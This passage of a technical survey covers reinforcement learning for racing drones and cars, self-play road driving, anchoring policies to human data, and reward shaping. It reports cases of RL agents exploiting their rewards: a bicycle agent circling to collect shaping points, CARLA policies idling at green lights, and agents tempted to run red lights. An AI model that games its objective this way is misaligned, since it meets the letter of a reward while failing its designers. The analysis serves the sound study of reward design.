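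The same penalties could produce different behaviour depending on the training opponents. Agents that trained only against the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions, while those that trained against aggressive opponents learned to keep away from other cars and became uncompetitive. Simple self-play also failed, because humans sometimes brake a fraction of a second earlier than GT Sophy would, and an agent trained only against copies of itself would run into the back of them. The designers eventually trained the agent against a mixture of the built-in drivers and well-behaved earlier agents.

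Even then, they did not trust the reward to identify the best policy. They saved thousands of policies, filtered them with automated tests, and had a committee study the results and videos. Test drivers then raced against the finalists and gave their opinions. For Sarthe's crowded start, the committee chose a separate policy that drove only the first 2,100 metres.

GT Sophy's racing etiquette was acceptable, but there is no sign that it was superhuman. In July the agents received two collision penalties and a warning, while the humans received one penalty. In the October race at Sarthe the agents received two penalties for excessive contact, and the humans received one penalty and two warnings. These numbers are too small to rank the two teams on etiquette, but they show that an agent can be much faster than its opponents and still no better at following the unwritten rules.

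GT Sophy has since become a permanent part of *Gran Turismo 7*. Researchers have also tried using language models to write its reward. According to Sony AI, a 2025 version that uses a camera view and motion sensors, without exact data on its opponents, won races against 19 other cars after starting last.

### Racing drones

GT Sophy raced in the same simulator it trained in. A real drone also has to deal with turbulence, falling battery voltage and blurred images. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) trained a drone called Swift in simulation, then used data from about 50 seconds of real flight to make the simulator more accurate.

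Swift raced three human champions over three laps of a course with seven gates, using only its onboard sensors. It won five of nine races against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. Of its ten losses, four involved a collision with the opponent, four involved a collision with a gate, and two were to a faster human.

Swift gained much of its time advantage in tight turns. The split-S, for example, is a half-loop down through two gates. The pilots were faster at its beginning and end, but Swift turned more tightly and was faster overall. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the pilots plan no more than one gate ahead, while RL can account for rewards further in the future.

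The pilots also turn early to face the next gate. Swift's reward included a bonus for pointing its camera at that gate, yet Swift turned later than the pilots did. Reward shaping of this kind encourages a human habit but does not require it, so the agent can depart from the habit when something else earns more reward. Swift also had no information about its opponent, so it kept taking risks when it was comfortably ahead, whereas a human pilot could slow down. No reward for lap speed would reveal this weakness.

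Swift's designers used a motion-capture system in the arena to refine its training. Later teams tried to do without one. *On Your Own* (2025) reports on a drone that outperformed professional pilots in an instrumented arena and was competitive with a champion in an arena without that equipment.

An April 2025 competition in Abu Dhabi was a more independent test, because the organisers supplied the drones, designed the track and banned outside positioning systems. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede et al., 2026) describes the winning entry, from Delft University of Technology. It used one camera, and its RL policy sent commands directly to the motors 500 times a second. The drone reached about 100 km/h and eliminated three human world champions in a row. None of the three recorded a finishing time against it, and it had no time in the final either, so the size of its lead is hard to judge from these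 heats. Its semi-final time of 16.59 seconds is a better guide, because the fastest time any of these pilots recorded in another heat was 19.71 seconds.

The fastest MonoRace policies were less reliable than the slower ones. One cautious policy completed 88.4% of its 43 flights, while the one that won the solo time trial completed five of seven. In a separate race between four autonomous drones, MonoRace crashed into another team's drone because it had no means of detecting the other aircraft. Some newer contests have no human pilots. Brejlová's *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších* reports on one in the United States that attracted thousands of teams, all with identical one-camera drones.

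### How a planned trajectory held drones back

Before RL took over, engineers usually flew racing drones by optimal control, which calculates commands from a mathematical model of the drone. One common version divides the task in two. A planner first computes the fastest trajectory, which specifies where the drone should be at every moment. A controller then tries to keep the drone on that schedule by minimising

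$$\sum_k \lVert x_k - x_k^{\text{ref}}\rVert_Q + \lVert u_k - u_k^{\text{ref}}\rVert_R$$

where $x_k$ is the drone's state, $u_k$ is the command, "ref" marks the planned values, and $Q$ and $R$ set how much each kind of deviation matters.

Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, compared this approach with an RL policy that had no planned trajectory. At each step, the policy received the reward

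$$r_k = \lVert g - p_{k-1}\rVert - \lVert g - p_k\rVert - b\lVert\omega_k\rVert$$

Here $g$ is the centre of the next gate, $p_k$ is the drone's position, and the last term is a small penalty for rotating quickly. The reward also included a penalty of 10 for a collision and a bonus of 10 for finishing. If the drone starts 10 metres from a gate, the first two terms add up to 10 by the time it reaches the centre, whatever route it takes. Because of discounting, that 10 is worth more when the drone earns it sooner. The reward therefore favours speed without specifying a route.

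The comparison included contouring control, a second form of optimal control that follows a planned path but sets its own timing. All three methods used the same simple model of the drone for planning or training. Song and colleagues then tested them on that model with some random variation, in a more realistic simulation, and on a real drone.

| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | RL |
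|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 4.92 s, 44% success | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic simulation | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

RL might have won because it optimises better, or because it had a better objective. Song and colleagues tested the first explanation by training an RL policy to follow the planned trajectory. It followed the plan less accurately than the optimal controller did, so RL was not the better optimiser. They then used the same RL algorithm with both objectives. In the realistic simulation, the policy trained to follow the trajectory failed, while the one trained on progress through the gates succeeded.

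A schedule keeps running when the drone falls behind. Suppose a weak battery leaves the drone two metres short of a gate when the plan has it two metres past the gate and already turning. The controller steers towards the planned position, and the direct route may pass through the gate's frame. Under the progress reward, by contrast, the drone still gains by flying to the centre of the gate. Splitting the task into planning and control was a reasonable decision, but it ruled out useful responses before the controller started.

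Optimal control can work on a real drone if engineers leave a margin. An earlier team tracked a trajectory that used less than the drone's full thrust and finished every lap, but took 6.12 seconds. RL took 5.35 seconds but failed in 15% of the real flights, so the choice between them depends on how serious a crash would be.

In June 2022, an RL policy from the same project also beat the three pilots who later raced Swift, in time trials. It flew closer to the edges of the gates than they did, which Song and colleagues attribute partly to its near-perfect position data from a motion-capture system. A safety margin suited to human eyesight and reactions may therefore be larger than a machine needs, but only while the machine's information is that good.

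### From the track to the road

Racing research applies most clearly to road cars in emergencies, when the tyres are close to losing their grip. *Race to Recovery* (2026), which uses learned racing to design safety systems for automated cars, calls RL the strongest demonstrated approach to control at the limit of handling. J. Christian Gerdes, a mechanical engineer at Stanford, told Scientific American that motion planners for automated cars tend to use physics-based optimisation, and that GT Sophy is a reason to revisit that preference. The experiments by Song and colleagues also support using RL, although flying a drone in an arena is very different from driving a car on a wet road.

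Most of the racing agents' other advantages disappear on the road. Each GT Sophy agent in the 2021 events specialised in one car on one track. Steven Shladover, a transport researcher at Berkeley, pointed out that the game has no cyclists, pedestrians, animals or objects falling off trucks. Racing drivers have also agreed to take part, and they expect some contact. Swift hit gates in four races and was still considered a champion-level pilot.

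Racing also has a clear score, so we can tell whether an unusual line was worth taking. In the October race at Seaside, two GT Sophy cars ran within inches of each other without touching, and Sony AI presents this as expert driving. A car that passed a cyclist at that distance would be doing what the squeezing policy did at the crosswalk, and GT Sophy's contact penalties would not apply because the car never touched the cyclist.

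Simulators may also be least reliable for the results that matter most to road safety. Bahnam and colleagues found that their simulator predicted MonoRace's real lap times closely but was worse at predicting crashes, because it did not accurately reproduce the errors in the drone's vision. A racing team can tolerate poor crash predictions if the drone wins, but anyone validating a road car needs to know the crash rate.

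## Road driving learned by self-play, with and without human examples

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple (2025) trained a road-driving policy by self-play in a simulator they named Gigaflow, without recordings of human behaviour. DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero in much the same way, but ordinary driving has no winner, and other drivers are neither opponents nor teammates. The Gigaflow policy beat specialised systems on three public benchmarks.

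### How Gigaflow trains a driver

One computer with eight graphics processors runs 38,400 simulated worlds at once, each with one to 150 road users. The designers started from eight maps covering 136 km of road, then stretched, sheared and mirrored them to make 128 variants. The simulator puts each agent at a random place on the road and gives it a random destination, with up to three waypoints.

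An agent observes the nearby lanes, road edges, stop lines and traffic lights, and the position, size and velocity of up to 20 neighbours, but not their destinations. Every 0.3 seconds it picks one of 12 actions, each combining a change in forward acceleration with a change in sideways acceleration.

A single neural network drives every agent. The paper gives its size as six million parameters, but half of these belong to the critic, which is used only in training, leaving three million for the driving policy. The policy's inputs include the agent's dimensions, handling and reward weights, so the same network can control something the size of a pedestrian or a seven-metre truck, and can drive cautiously or recklessly.

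Training uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common RL algorithm. When an action turns out better than the critic predicted, PPO makes it more likely, but limits how much the policy can change in one update. Most driving is uneventful and turns out as the critic predicted, so there is little to learn from it. The designers therefore discarded every step where the gap between outcome and prediction was below 1% of a running estimate of the largest gap. This removed about 80% of the data and more than doubled the speed of training.

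A full run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days. At the stated price of less than $5 per million km, it costs less than $8,000.

The reward has nine terms. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws most of their weights at random for each agent.

| Term | What it does | Range of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Adds 1 for reaching a waypoint or the destination | Fixed |
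| Collision | Penalises hitting a vehicle or pedestrian, more at higher speed | 0 to 3, plus 0.1 per m/s |
| Off-road | Penalises leaving the road | 0 to 3 |
| Comfort | Penalises hard acceleration, braking or cornering, and sudden changes in them | 0 to 0.1 |
| Lane | Gives small rewards for pointing along the lane and keeping near a preferred line in it | Random |
| Velocity | Gives a small reward for moving along the lane faster than 2.5 m/s | Fixed |
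| Reverse | Gives a small penalty for driving backwards | Random |
| Stop line | Penalises crossing the line at a red light | 0 to 1 |
| Time | Gives a tiny penalty at each step unless the car is stationary | Fixed |

The random weights make agents drive differently from one another. At 10 metres per second, an agent with a collision weight of 0 loses 1 point in a crash, the same amount it gains at the next waypoint. An agent with a weight of 3 loses 4 points. Agents can't see each other's weights, so a careful agent has to be ready for careless ones. The designers also made up to 5% of agents occasionally blind to other vehicles, and made up to 10% brake sharply for no reason.

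Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call this reward "minimalistic". Cornelisse and colleagues cite the same nine terms as an example of laborious reward engineering, although Eugene Vinitsky is an author of both papers. The second description seems closer, because the lane and reversing terms are expert heuristics and the designers also had to anticipate how a reward-maximiser would treat a red light. When future rewards are discounted, an agent can gain more by running a long red light and accepting the penalty than by waiting. The designers therefore limited red lights to ten seconds during training, so that law-abiding agents would never learn to run them. The trained policy still waited at the longer red lights in the benchmarks.

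### Results against specialists

The tests were "zero-shot", meaning the policy had no further training on each benchmark's data. In CARLA, the car drives routes of one to three kilometres with staged hazards, such as a pedestrian who darts into the road. NuPlan and Waymax scenarios start from recorded real traffic and last 8 to 14 seconds. In both, simple rule-based drivers control the other cars.

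| Benchmark | Gigaflow | Best specialist | Type of specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, leaderboard test routes | 93 | 90 | Hand-designed driver |
| CARLA, LAV routes | 99 | 94 | Hand-designed driver |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 92 | 83 | Hand-designed driver |
| nuPlan, Val14 | 93.8 | 92.2 | Planner that searches with a generative model |
| Waymax | 99.2 | At most 94.3 | Imitation learning |

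These results are strong and hard to achieve, since the smaller self-play project in Tartu scored between 17 and 30 on the same CARLA routes. CARLA provides the weakest evidence that the policy generalises, because all of Gigaflow's training maps are distorted versions of CARLA maps. The policy also left the road more often than the hand-designed driver on two of the three sets of routes. Waymax has no overall score, so Cusumano-Towner and colleagues created one from progress, collisions and off-road driving. But the separate figures support the same ranking. The policy collided in 0.43% of scenarios and the imitation learner in 4.59%.

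The benchmarks also define good driving differently. CARLA penalises running a red light almost as heavily as hitting another vehicle, while nuPlan ignores red lights and strongly rewards progress. A policy that had only learned to exploit one scoring formula would probably do badly under the other.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues watched every Waymax collision, 187 in 44,097 scenarios, and sorted them by cause:

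- In 55.6%, or 104 collisions, a car controlled by the benchmark did something the policy could not avoid, such as swerving straight into it.
- In 41.7%, or 78 collisions, the scenario began with the car already touching something, usually a pedestrian.
- In 2.7%, or five collisions, the policy was at fault and could have avoided the crash.

The designers classified their own system's collisions, but they published videos so that others could check. If their classification is right, the benchmark can no longer measure much improvement in this policy, because 182 of the 187 collisions would remain even if the policy drove perfectly.

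### Manoeuvres that nobody scripted

As training went on, the agents began to zipper merge, taking turns where two lanes become one. They got through crowded roundabouts and cleared occasional gridlocks. When an accident blocked the road, some made a multi-point turn and took another route.

Such skills develop slowly. In one test, an obstruction closes all but one lane of a motorway, and the cars have to merge. After 100 million steps of training, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they drove forward safely, but only those already on the correct side got through. After 10 billion, cars from the far lane sometimes got through too. Every car succeeded reliably after 100 billion steps, or about 90 million km, which is far more practice than a human learner could get or would need.

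Other tests changed only one detail. When the designers blocked the road 156 metres ahead, the policy took another route. A slim vehicle squeezed past an obstacle, a compact one made a U-turn, and a larger one made a three-point turn. With traffic approaching, the car drove round the block instead of turning in the road. In one scene, it briefly entered the oncoming lane to avoid an accelerating tailgater.

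Good human drivers already do most of these things, just as human Go players already knew the corner sequences that AlphaGo Zero rediscovered before it found its own. The behaviours show that an agent can learn a lot of ordinary road sense without human examples, but not that it knows anything about driving that experts don't. The move into the oncoming lane comes closest to new knowledge, since few instructors would teach it, but a single diagram of a staged scene cannot establish that it was the best option.

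"Unscripted" behaviour can still reflect expert influence. The designers included a random penalty for reversing, which makes some agents turn in the road and others circle the block.

### Three million kilometres among copies

The best-known result is that the policy drove an average of more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years, between incidents. For reference, the paper notes that drivers in the United States average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. The two numbers measure different things, so they do not show that the policy is nearly four times as safe as a person.

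All 50 cars in each world of this test used the same policy, with the maximum penalties for collisions and for leaving the road, so there were no reckless drivers like those in training. The designers removed the random disturbances to the cars' movements and replaced the erratic traffic lights with regular ones. They also increased the policy's decision rate from about three to 15 times a second and fed it vehicle sizes slightly larger than the true ones, which added a safety margin.

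The test is harder in one respect because an incident includes every collision and every departure from the road, whereas people do not report most minor scrapes to the police. The human crash rate also varies greatly with the setting, and the paper cites one crash per 24,800 km for San Francisco.

The Waymax results suggest how much the policy's collision rate depends on the other cars on the road. Each scenario covers less than 100 metres, so all 44,097 total less than 4,410 km. The policy caused five collisions over that distance, or at least one every 880 km or so. This isn't an estimate of a real crash rate either, because the scenes contain errors from real sensors and the benchmark's cars sometimes behave absurdly. But the policy's rate of at-fault collisions per kilometre in Waymax was thousands of times its rate of incidents of any kind among copies of itself. The 3 million km figure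 is good evidence that the policy can run a stable traffic simulation, which is how Cusumano-Towner and colleagues present it, but it is little evidence of how safely the policy would drive among other drivers.

The simulator also gave the policy the positions of nearby vehicles, which a real car has to work out from cameras and other sensors. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* describes one way to close this gap. A teacher policy first learns by self-play from exact positions. A second policy, which sees only simple rendered images, then learns to imitate the teacher while driving in traffic made up of copies of itself. Finally, the researchers retrain only the part that interprets images, using real ones. In a photorealistic simulator, the resulting policy scored 38.5, just above the 38.1 of the best model trained on human trajectories. Both scores are low, which suggests that perception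 is still a large part of the problem.

### Why copies are not enough

Two cars meet in a narrow street, and each has to pull over to its own right or left. They pass if both go right or both go left, and collide otherwise.

| | The other car pulls right | The other car pulls left |
|---|---|---|
| **This car pulls right** | 1 | −1 |
| **This car pulls left** | −1 | 1 |

Copies of a policy score 1 every time, whether they always pull left or always pull right. Self-play may settle on either, and the score would not show that the choice was arbitrary. If the policy has settled on left and all the human drivers pull right, it collides with every one.

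Perfect play in Go avoids this problem, because a strategy that can match the best possible opponent does at least as well against any other. Amateurs could beat KataGo with ring attacks because it did not play perfectly.

Maps and traffic laws specify which side to drive on, but many driving conventions are unwritten. Drivers have to judge how small a gap they can enter without offending anyone, or who goes first when two cars reach a bottleneck together. Gigaflow handles these conventions through its reward terms and its mixture of characters, which train the policy to cope with many kinds of driver. On a Waymo test of how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic, Gigaflow scored 0.62, while the best imitation models scored about 0.66 and the recordings themselves 0.72. Gigaflow fell furthest behind the imitation models in matching recorded speeds.

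### Adding thirty minutes of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues tried a different remedy, which they call "spiced self-play". They simplified the reward to +1 for reaching the destination, −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise, with no terms for lanes, comfort or reversing. The agents learn driving conventions from a small amount of human data.

The first stage is behaviour cloning. From the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, the researchers took 200 recordings of nine seconds each, about 30 minutes in total, of an expert driving a Waymo car by hand. They trained a network $\tau$, the anchor, to give high probability to what the human did, by minimising

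$$-\sum_i \log \tau(a_i \mid o_i)$$

where $o_i$ is what the driver's car could observe at one moment and $a_i$ is the action the human took.

In the second stage, the anchor stays fixed while a new policy $\pi$ learns from scratch by self-play. Training minimises

$$L_{\text{PPO}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_o\left[\sum_a \tau(a \mid o)\,\log\frac{\tau(a \mid o)}{\pi(a \mid o)}\right]$$

The first part is the usual PPO loss, which pushes the policy towards higher reward. The sum in the second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's action probabilities are from the anchor's. It is zero when the two match and grows when the policy assigns low probability to actions that a human would often take. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.075.

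Suppose the anchor waits at some junction 80% of the time and goes 20% of the time. A policy that goes 99% of the time has a divergence of about 3.2, which adds 0.24 to the loss. A policy that waits half the time has a divergence of 0.19, which adds only 0.014. The policy can still go almost every time if going earns enough extra reward to offset the larger penalty.

The average $\mathbb{E}_o$ is taken over situations the policy itself gets into, including those the human driver never encountered. This should reduce the compounding errors of plain imitation. The policy trained for about 63 simulated years, which took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

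### What the anchor changed

The main test used 10,000 new scenes. The policy drove one car, and every other road user repeated its recorded movements. A collision counted as the policy's fault if the other vehicle was in front of the policy's car and the car was moving towards it. The imitation baseline is a version of SMART, a model that learned from the whole Waymo training set. A "clean arrival" means the car reached its destination without colliding or leaving the road.

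| Policy | Human driving used | At-fault collisions | Off-road | Clean arrivals | Collisions among copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% | 1.0% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% | 0.2% |
| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% | 6.1% |

The anchor cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds but more than doubled off-road events, so the share of clean arrivals hardly changed.

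That trade-off may still be worthwhile. Of the self-play policy's at-fault collisions, 23.3% changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, above which the risk of serious injury rises steeply. With the anchor, the share was 2.0%. But the researchers did not measure how serious the off-road events were, which could range from clipping a kerb to driving onto a crowded pavement.

Some of the off-road events may come from the data, since a policy that learns to drive like the recordings could reproduce their apparent mistakes. When the researchers replayed human drives exactly, 0.8% of them crossed a road edge on the simulator's map. When they rounded the movements to the steps available to the policy, the share rose to 1.2%, close to the anchored policy's 1.4%.

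The two policies also drive very differently. The policy trained by self-play alone finished an episode in 3.8 seconds on average, because discounting favors earlier rewards, while the anchored policy took 6.4 seconds. The unanchored policy drove through narrow gaps, much like the squeezing policy at the crosswalk. The anchored policy kept greater distances and gave way at junctions. The human data therefore added a safety margin that the reward did not include. The anchoring penalty would also discourage the rolling policy if all the recorded drivers had stopped at the line.

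The training used human data beyond the 30 minutes. Both self-play policies trained on 50,000 recorded scenes, which provided the road layout and each road user's starting point and destination. When the anchored policy trained on only ten scenes, its at-fault collision rate was 14%. Recordings of where people drive are cheaper to collect than good examples of how they drive.

### Humans who cannot react

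A replayed driver never brakes or swerves in response to the car under test. This can make a policy look worse than it is, because a person would often have avoided the crash. It can also favour a timid policy over one that sensibly expects others to cooperate. The fault rule also favours timid policies, because a car that brakes suddenly and gets hit from behind is not at fault, however unreasonable the braking was.

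Cornelisse and colleagues repeated the test on the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths, once with replayed recordings of human drivers and once with simple rule-based drivers that slow down for a car ahead.

| Policy | At fault, replayed humans | At fault, reactive drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| With a 30-minute anchor | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| With a 3-hour anchor | 2.8% | 3.6% |
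| With a 30-hour anchor | 2.1% | 2.2% |

When the traffic could react, the advantage of the 30-minute anchor shrank from 2.3 percentage points to 1.0, and the three-hour anchor's advantage almost disappeared. The margins of error are around 0.4 points, so the order of the three anchors means little. The anchor probably helps, but by less than the headline comparison implies. Unlike people, the rule-based drivers cannot be confused or annoyed by a car that ignores local custom.

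Training only against replayed human drivers does not solve the problem, because the policies learn to deal with traffic that never responds. Policies trained this way had at-fault collision rates of 0.2% to 0.3% when driving among the replayed humans, but 0.8% to 1.2% among copies of themselves.

### A stronger anchor, and none at all

Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACER*, had already tried a much larger anchor. Their reference model learned from Waymo's recordings and sees the whole scene, while the self-play policy sees only its surroundings. The policy receives the reward

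$$r_t = r_t^{\text{task}} + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's probability for the action the policy took. Training also penalises the KL divergence, but in the opposite direction from spiced self-play:

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid o_t)\,\log\frac{\pi(a \mid o_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s_t)}$$

This version penalises the policy for actions that people rarely take. If the policy always takes an action to which the reference model assigns a probability of one half, the divergence is 0.7. If the reference model assigns it a probability of 1 in 10,000, which is what AlphaGo calculated for a human playing move 37, the divergence is 9.2. The policy can still choose such an action, but only for a much larger reward.

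On the Waymo realism test, self-play alone scored 0.710, SPACeR 0.741 and the best imitation model 0.766. The KL penalty accounted for most of the gain, and the extra reward for likely actions added little. With the penalty in place, removing the reward for reaching a destination did not make the driving less realistic. SPACeR also ran about ten times as fast as the imitation models, which matters if safety tests are to use thousands of its agents as traffic.

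A poor anchor worked almost as well as a good one, and it did not limit the policy to its own level of skill. A policy guided by a small reference model scored 0.732, although the reference model itself scored only 0.636. In spiced self-play, the 30-minute anchor arrived cleanly in 37% of scenes when it drove by itself, while the policy it guided did so in 96.8%.

Chang and colleagues also found a flaw in the realism score. In one scene the recorded driver turned into a car park, while SPACeR drove straight on without leaving the road. SPACeR scored lower because its path did not match the recording. When sensor errors made a recorded car appear to leave the road, agents that repeated the error scored better. A tester who used human likeness as a safety measure would therefore reject some good policies.

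Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) went back to using no human demonstrations in *TerraZero*. They object that an earlier anchored method "tethers behavior" to recorded driving and stops self-play from exploring beyond it. Three of them, including Chang, had also worked on SPACeR.

TerraZero keeps Gigaflow's style of reward but uses maps of real cities. It also adds road users that follow handwritten rules, including jaywalkers, parked lorries, construction crews, crashed cars and drivers with different temperaments, so the policy cannot rely on everyone behaving as it does. On nuPlan's Val14 test it scored 94.19, slightly above Gigaflow's 93.8 and well above the 85.37 of the best pure imitation model. According to Wu and colleagues, it also leads on InterPlan, a set of rare and difficult scenes, and its traffic is about as realistic as that of the best anchored method. *TerraTransfer* (2026)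 builds on the same simulator to train an end-to-end driver, again without expert demonstrations.

TerraZero received expert knowledge in other ways. The InterPlan benchmark consists of situations such as construction zones, accident sites and jaywalking pedestrians, and TerraZero's designers had written generators for all three. They also set the policy's adjustable reward weights separately for each benchmark. The map gives the direction of each lane and the reward penalises driving against it, so the policy did not have to guess which side to use in left-hand traffic, although Wu and colleagues describe it as driving on the left there without explicit supervision.

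### Safety anchor or limit

The case for human data is strongest where driving depends on shared conventions. Pulling left when everyone else pulls right is a mistake however skilled the driver is, and recordings of human driving are an easy source of thousands of small customs that no designer would think to list. The results on giving way and on severe collisions support this, though the advantage is smaller in reactive traffic.

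Cornelisse and colleagues compared their anchored policy with self-play on a three-outcome reward, which is much cruder than Gigaflow's, so the comparison does not show that human data works better than a carefully written reward. TerraZero's results suggest that detailed rewards and varied traffic can provide much of the same benefit as human data. The choice may depend on whether it is easier to write nine reward terms correctly or to collect half an hour of good human driving.

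The argument that human data limits an agent is strongest in emergencies. Recorded driving is mostly routine, and 30 minutes of it may contain no near-crashes. When a lorry jackknifes ahead, the anchor's probabilities are extrapolated from ordinary traffic, but the penalty pulls the policy towards them just as strongly. GT Sophy's faster lines came from skills that its human rivals lacked, and an agent that can control a sliding car better than a person should not have to imitate human drivers in a skid. The experiments so far measure average collisions and resemblance to recordings, neither of which would show whether an anchor had suppressed a better evasive manoeuvre.

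Human habits are therefore worth copying where they coordinate traffic, but less so where they only reflect slow reactions or limited control. The KL penalty applies equally to both kinds of habit, and Cornelisse and colleagues used the same $\lambda$ in every situation. Designers could try weakening the penalty when a collision is close, because avoiding it then matters more than following custom.

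## Expert-written rewards: what they cap and what they leave open

Designers who train an agent without human recordings still put their ideas about driving into the reward. This can go wrong in two opposite ways, and some rewards have both faults. A reward that favors the expert's habits can limit the agent to them. A reward that omits something every human driver takes for granted leaves a gap that the agent may find.

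### Hints that leave the best policy unchanged

A driving agent that earns a reward only for reaching its destination may drive aimlessly for a very long time before it earns one. Reward shaping adds extra rewards along the way to guide it, but the agent maximises the total reward, including these extra ones.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrates the danger with a bicycle on a short path to a goal. Every move loses 1 point except the last, which reaches the goal and earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each earlier move towards the goal. A move forward and a move back now earn a total of 2 − 1 = 1 point, so a bicycle that goes back and forth for long enough outscores one that reaches the goal. Something similar happened in 1998, when Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards its goal but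 did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which hints are safe. The designer assigns each state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number that estimates how promising the state is. A move from $s$ to $s'$ then adds

$$\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the ordinary reward. The theorem states that these additions leave the optimal policy unchanged, however badly the designer chose the potentials. If the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, the bicycle has to pay back 3 points whenever it retreats. A move forward and a move back then cost 2 points in total, as they did before the designer added any hints.

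The hints cancel when we add them up. Over an episode of $N$ steps,

$$\text{return with hints} = \text{ordinary return} + \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potentials of the intermediate states cancel because each is added once and subtracted once. The agent can't change the starting state's potential, $\Phi(s_0)$, but its actions affect the final state $s_N$ and therefore $\Phi(s_N)$. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two endings, one worth 0 points with a potential of 1,000 and the other worth 100 points with a potential of 10. Without discounting, the 0-point ending scores 1,000 and the 100-point ending only 110. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops fixes this.

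For a car, the potential might be the percentage of the route completed. A car that crashes at 90% has collected 90 points in hints. If the designer sets the potential to zero at the crash, the last step subtracts all 90 points.

Most shaped driving rewards do not have this form. Suppose a designer penalises the car by 0.01 points for each metre it is from the lane centre, ten times a second. A car that moves 1.5 metres off centre for five seconds to give a cyclist room loses 0.75 points. If the designer uses the same penalty as a potential instead, and we ignore discounting, the car loses 0.015 points as it moves out and regains them as it moves back, so its total does not change.

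Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward may change the optimal policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. Such rewards do not always do harm. Potential-based hints preserve the optimal policy only for the reward that the designer started with. At the crosswalk, where that reward omitted near misses, the hints would leave the squeezing policy exactly as attractive as before.

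Designers rarely use this protection. None of the eight shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues examined closely came with a separate unshaped version or any such guarantee. One of the eight, for a racing game, clearly capped how well the cars could drive. Unlike GT Sophy's reward, it kept pulling the cars to the middle of the track, and its designers wrote that this was partly why they missed the best lines.

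### What happened when the hints came out

*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) compares a typical shaped driving reward with a much simpler one. The shaped reward comes from Roach, a popular RL driver for the CARLA simulator. It adds up terms for how close the car is to the speed, position and heading set by handwritten rules. Jaeger and colleagues argue that this limits performance, because the agent earns the most reward by matching those values even where the rules are wrong.

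The rules also created a loophole. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car collects the full speed reward for as long as the light stays red. Lights in CARLA are often red for a long time and green only briefly. Some policies learned to stay stopped when the light turned green and wait for the next red. In many training runs the policy eventually stopped doing this, but the final policy still slowed down as it approached green lights.

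The simpler reward for each step is

$$r_t = RC_t \times p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots - T$$

$RC_t$ is the percentage of the route that the car completed in that step, so the whole route is worth up to 100 points and waiting at a light earns nothing. Each factor $p$ is 1 unless the car is breaking a soft rule such as the speed limit, when it drops below 1, so a car that speeds earns less for the same stretch of road. A collision or other major infraction ends the episode, and $T$ subtracts a further point if the cause was a collision or a red light.

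Jaeger and colleagues trained policies on both rewards with PPO, the algorithm Gigaflow also used. They varied the mini-batch size, the number of simulated steps the algorithm averages over for each update. The table gives CARLA's driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that shrinks with every infraction. Each score is an average over five training runs.

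| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach's shaped reward | 34 | 2 |
| Route completion | 21 | 38 |

The expert's hints helped when mini-batches were small, but with larger ones, training on the shaped reward got stuck. On many routes the car did not drive at all, since a parked car scores well for position and heading. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that averaging over more steps smooths out the random variation that would otherwise get training unstuck.

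Large mini-batches matter because they let designers spread training over many simulators. With 300 million steps instead of 10 million, and a mini-batch of 16,384, the policy trained with the simple reward improved its score from 31 to 64. This final policy, CaRL, beat the Roach method, which scored 22 with its original settings, and PlanT, which scored 62 after learning to imitate a rule-based driver. These scores come from a harder version of the Longest6 routes, so they are not comparable with Gigaflow's 92.

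The experiment is stronger evidence that hints can obstruct training than that they limit how well the trained driver can perform. Roach's rules would allow a score far above 2, so the limit they impose cannot explain that result. At each reward's better mini-batch size, the scores are 38 and 34, a small difference given that runs with Roach's reward varied by about 7 points. Most of CaRL's lead over Roach comes from better training settings and 30 times as much data, although the simple reward made training at that scale possible.

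CaRL did not outperform the experts either. PDM-Lite, the rule-based driver that PlanT imitates, scored 73. It has an unfair advantage, because it has advance information about which staged hazard is coming and special rules for some of them. Jaeger and colleagues reasonably doubt that anyone could write such rules for every rare event on real roads, but CaRL also trained on the same seven types of hazard it was tested on. On nuPlan, CaRL scored 91.3 in replayed traffic and 90.6 in reactive traffic, the best of the learned drivers, while a rule-based planner scored 92.8 and 92.1. Gigaflow did beat hand-designed drivers even though its reward included lane hints, so such hints do not always keep an agent below expert level.

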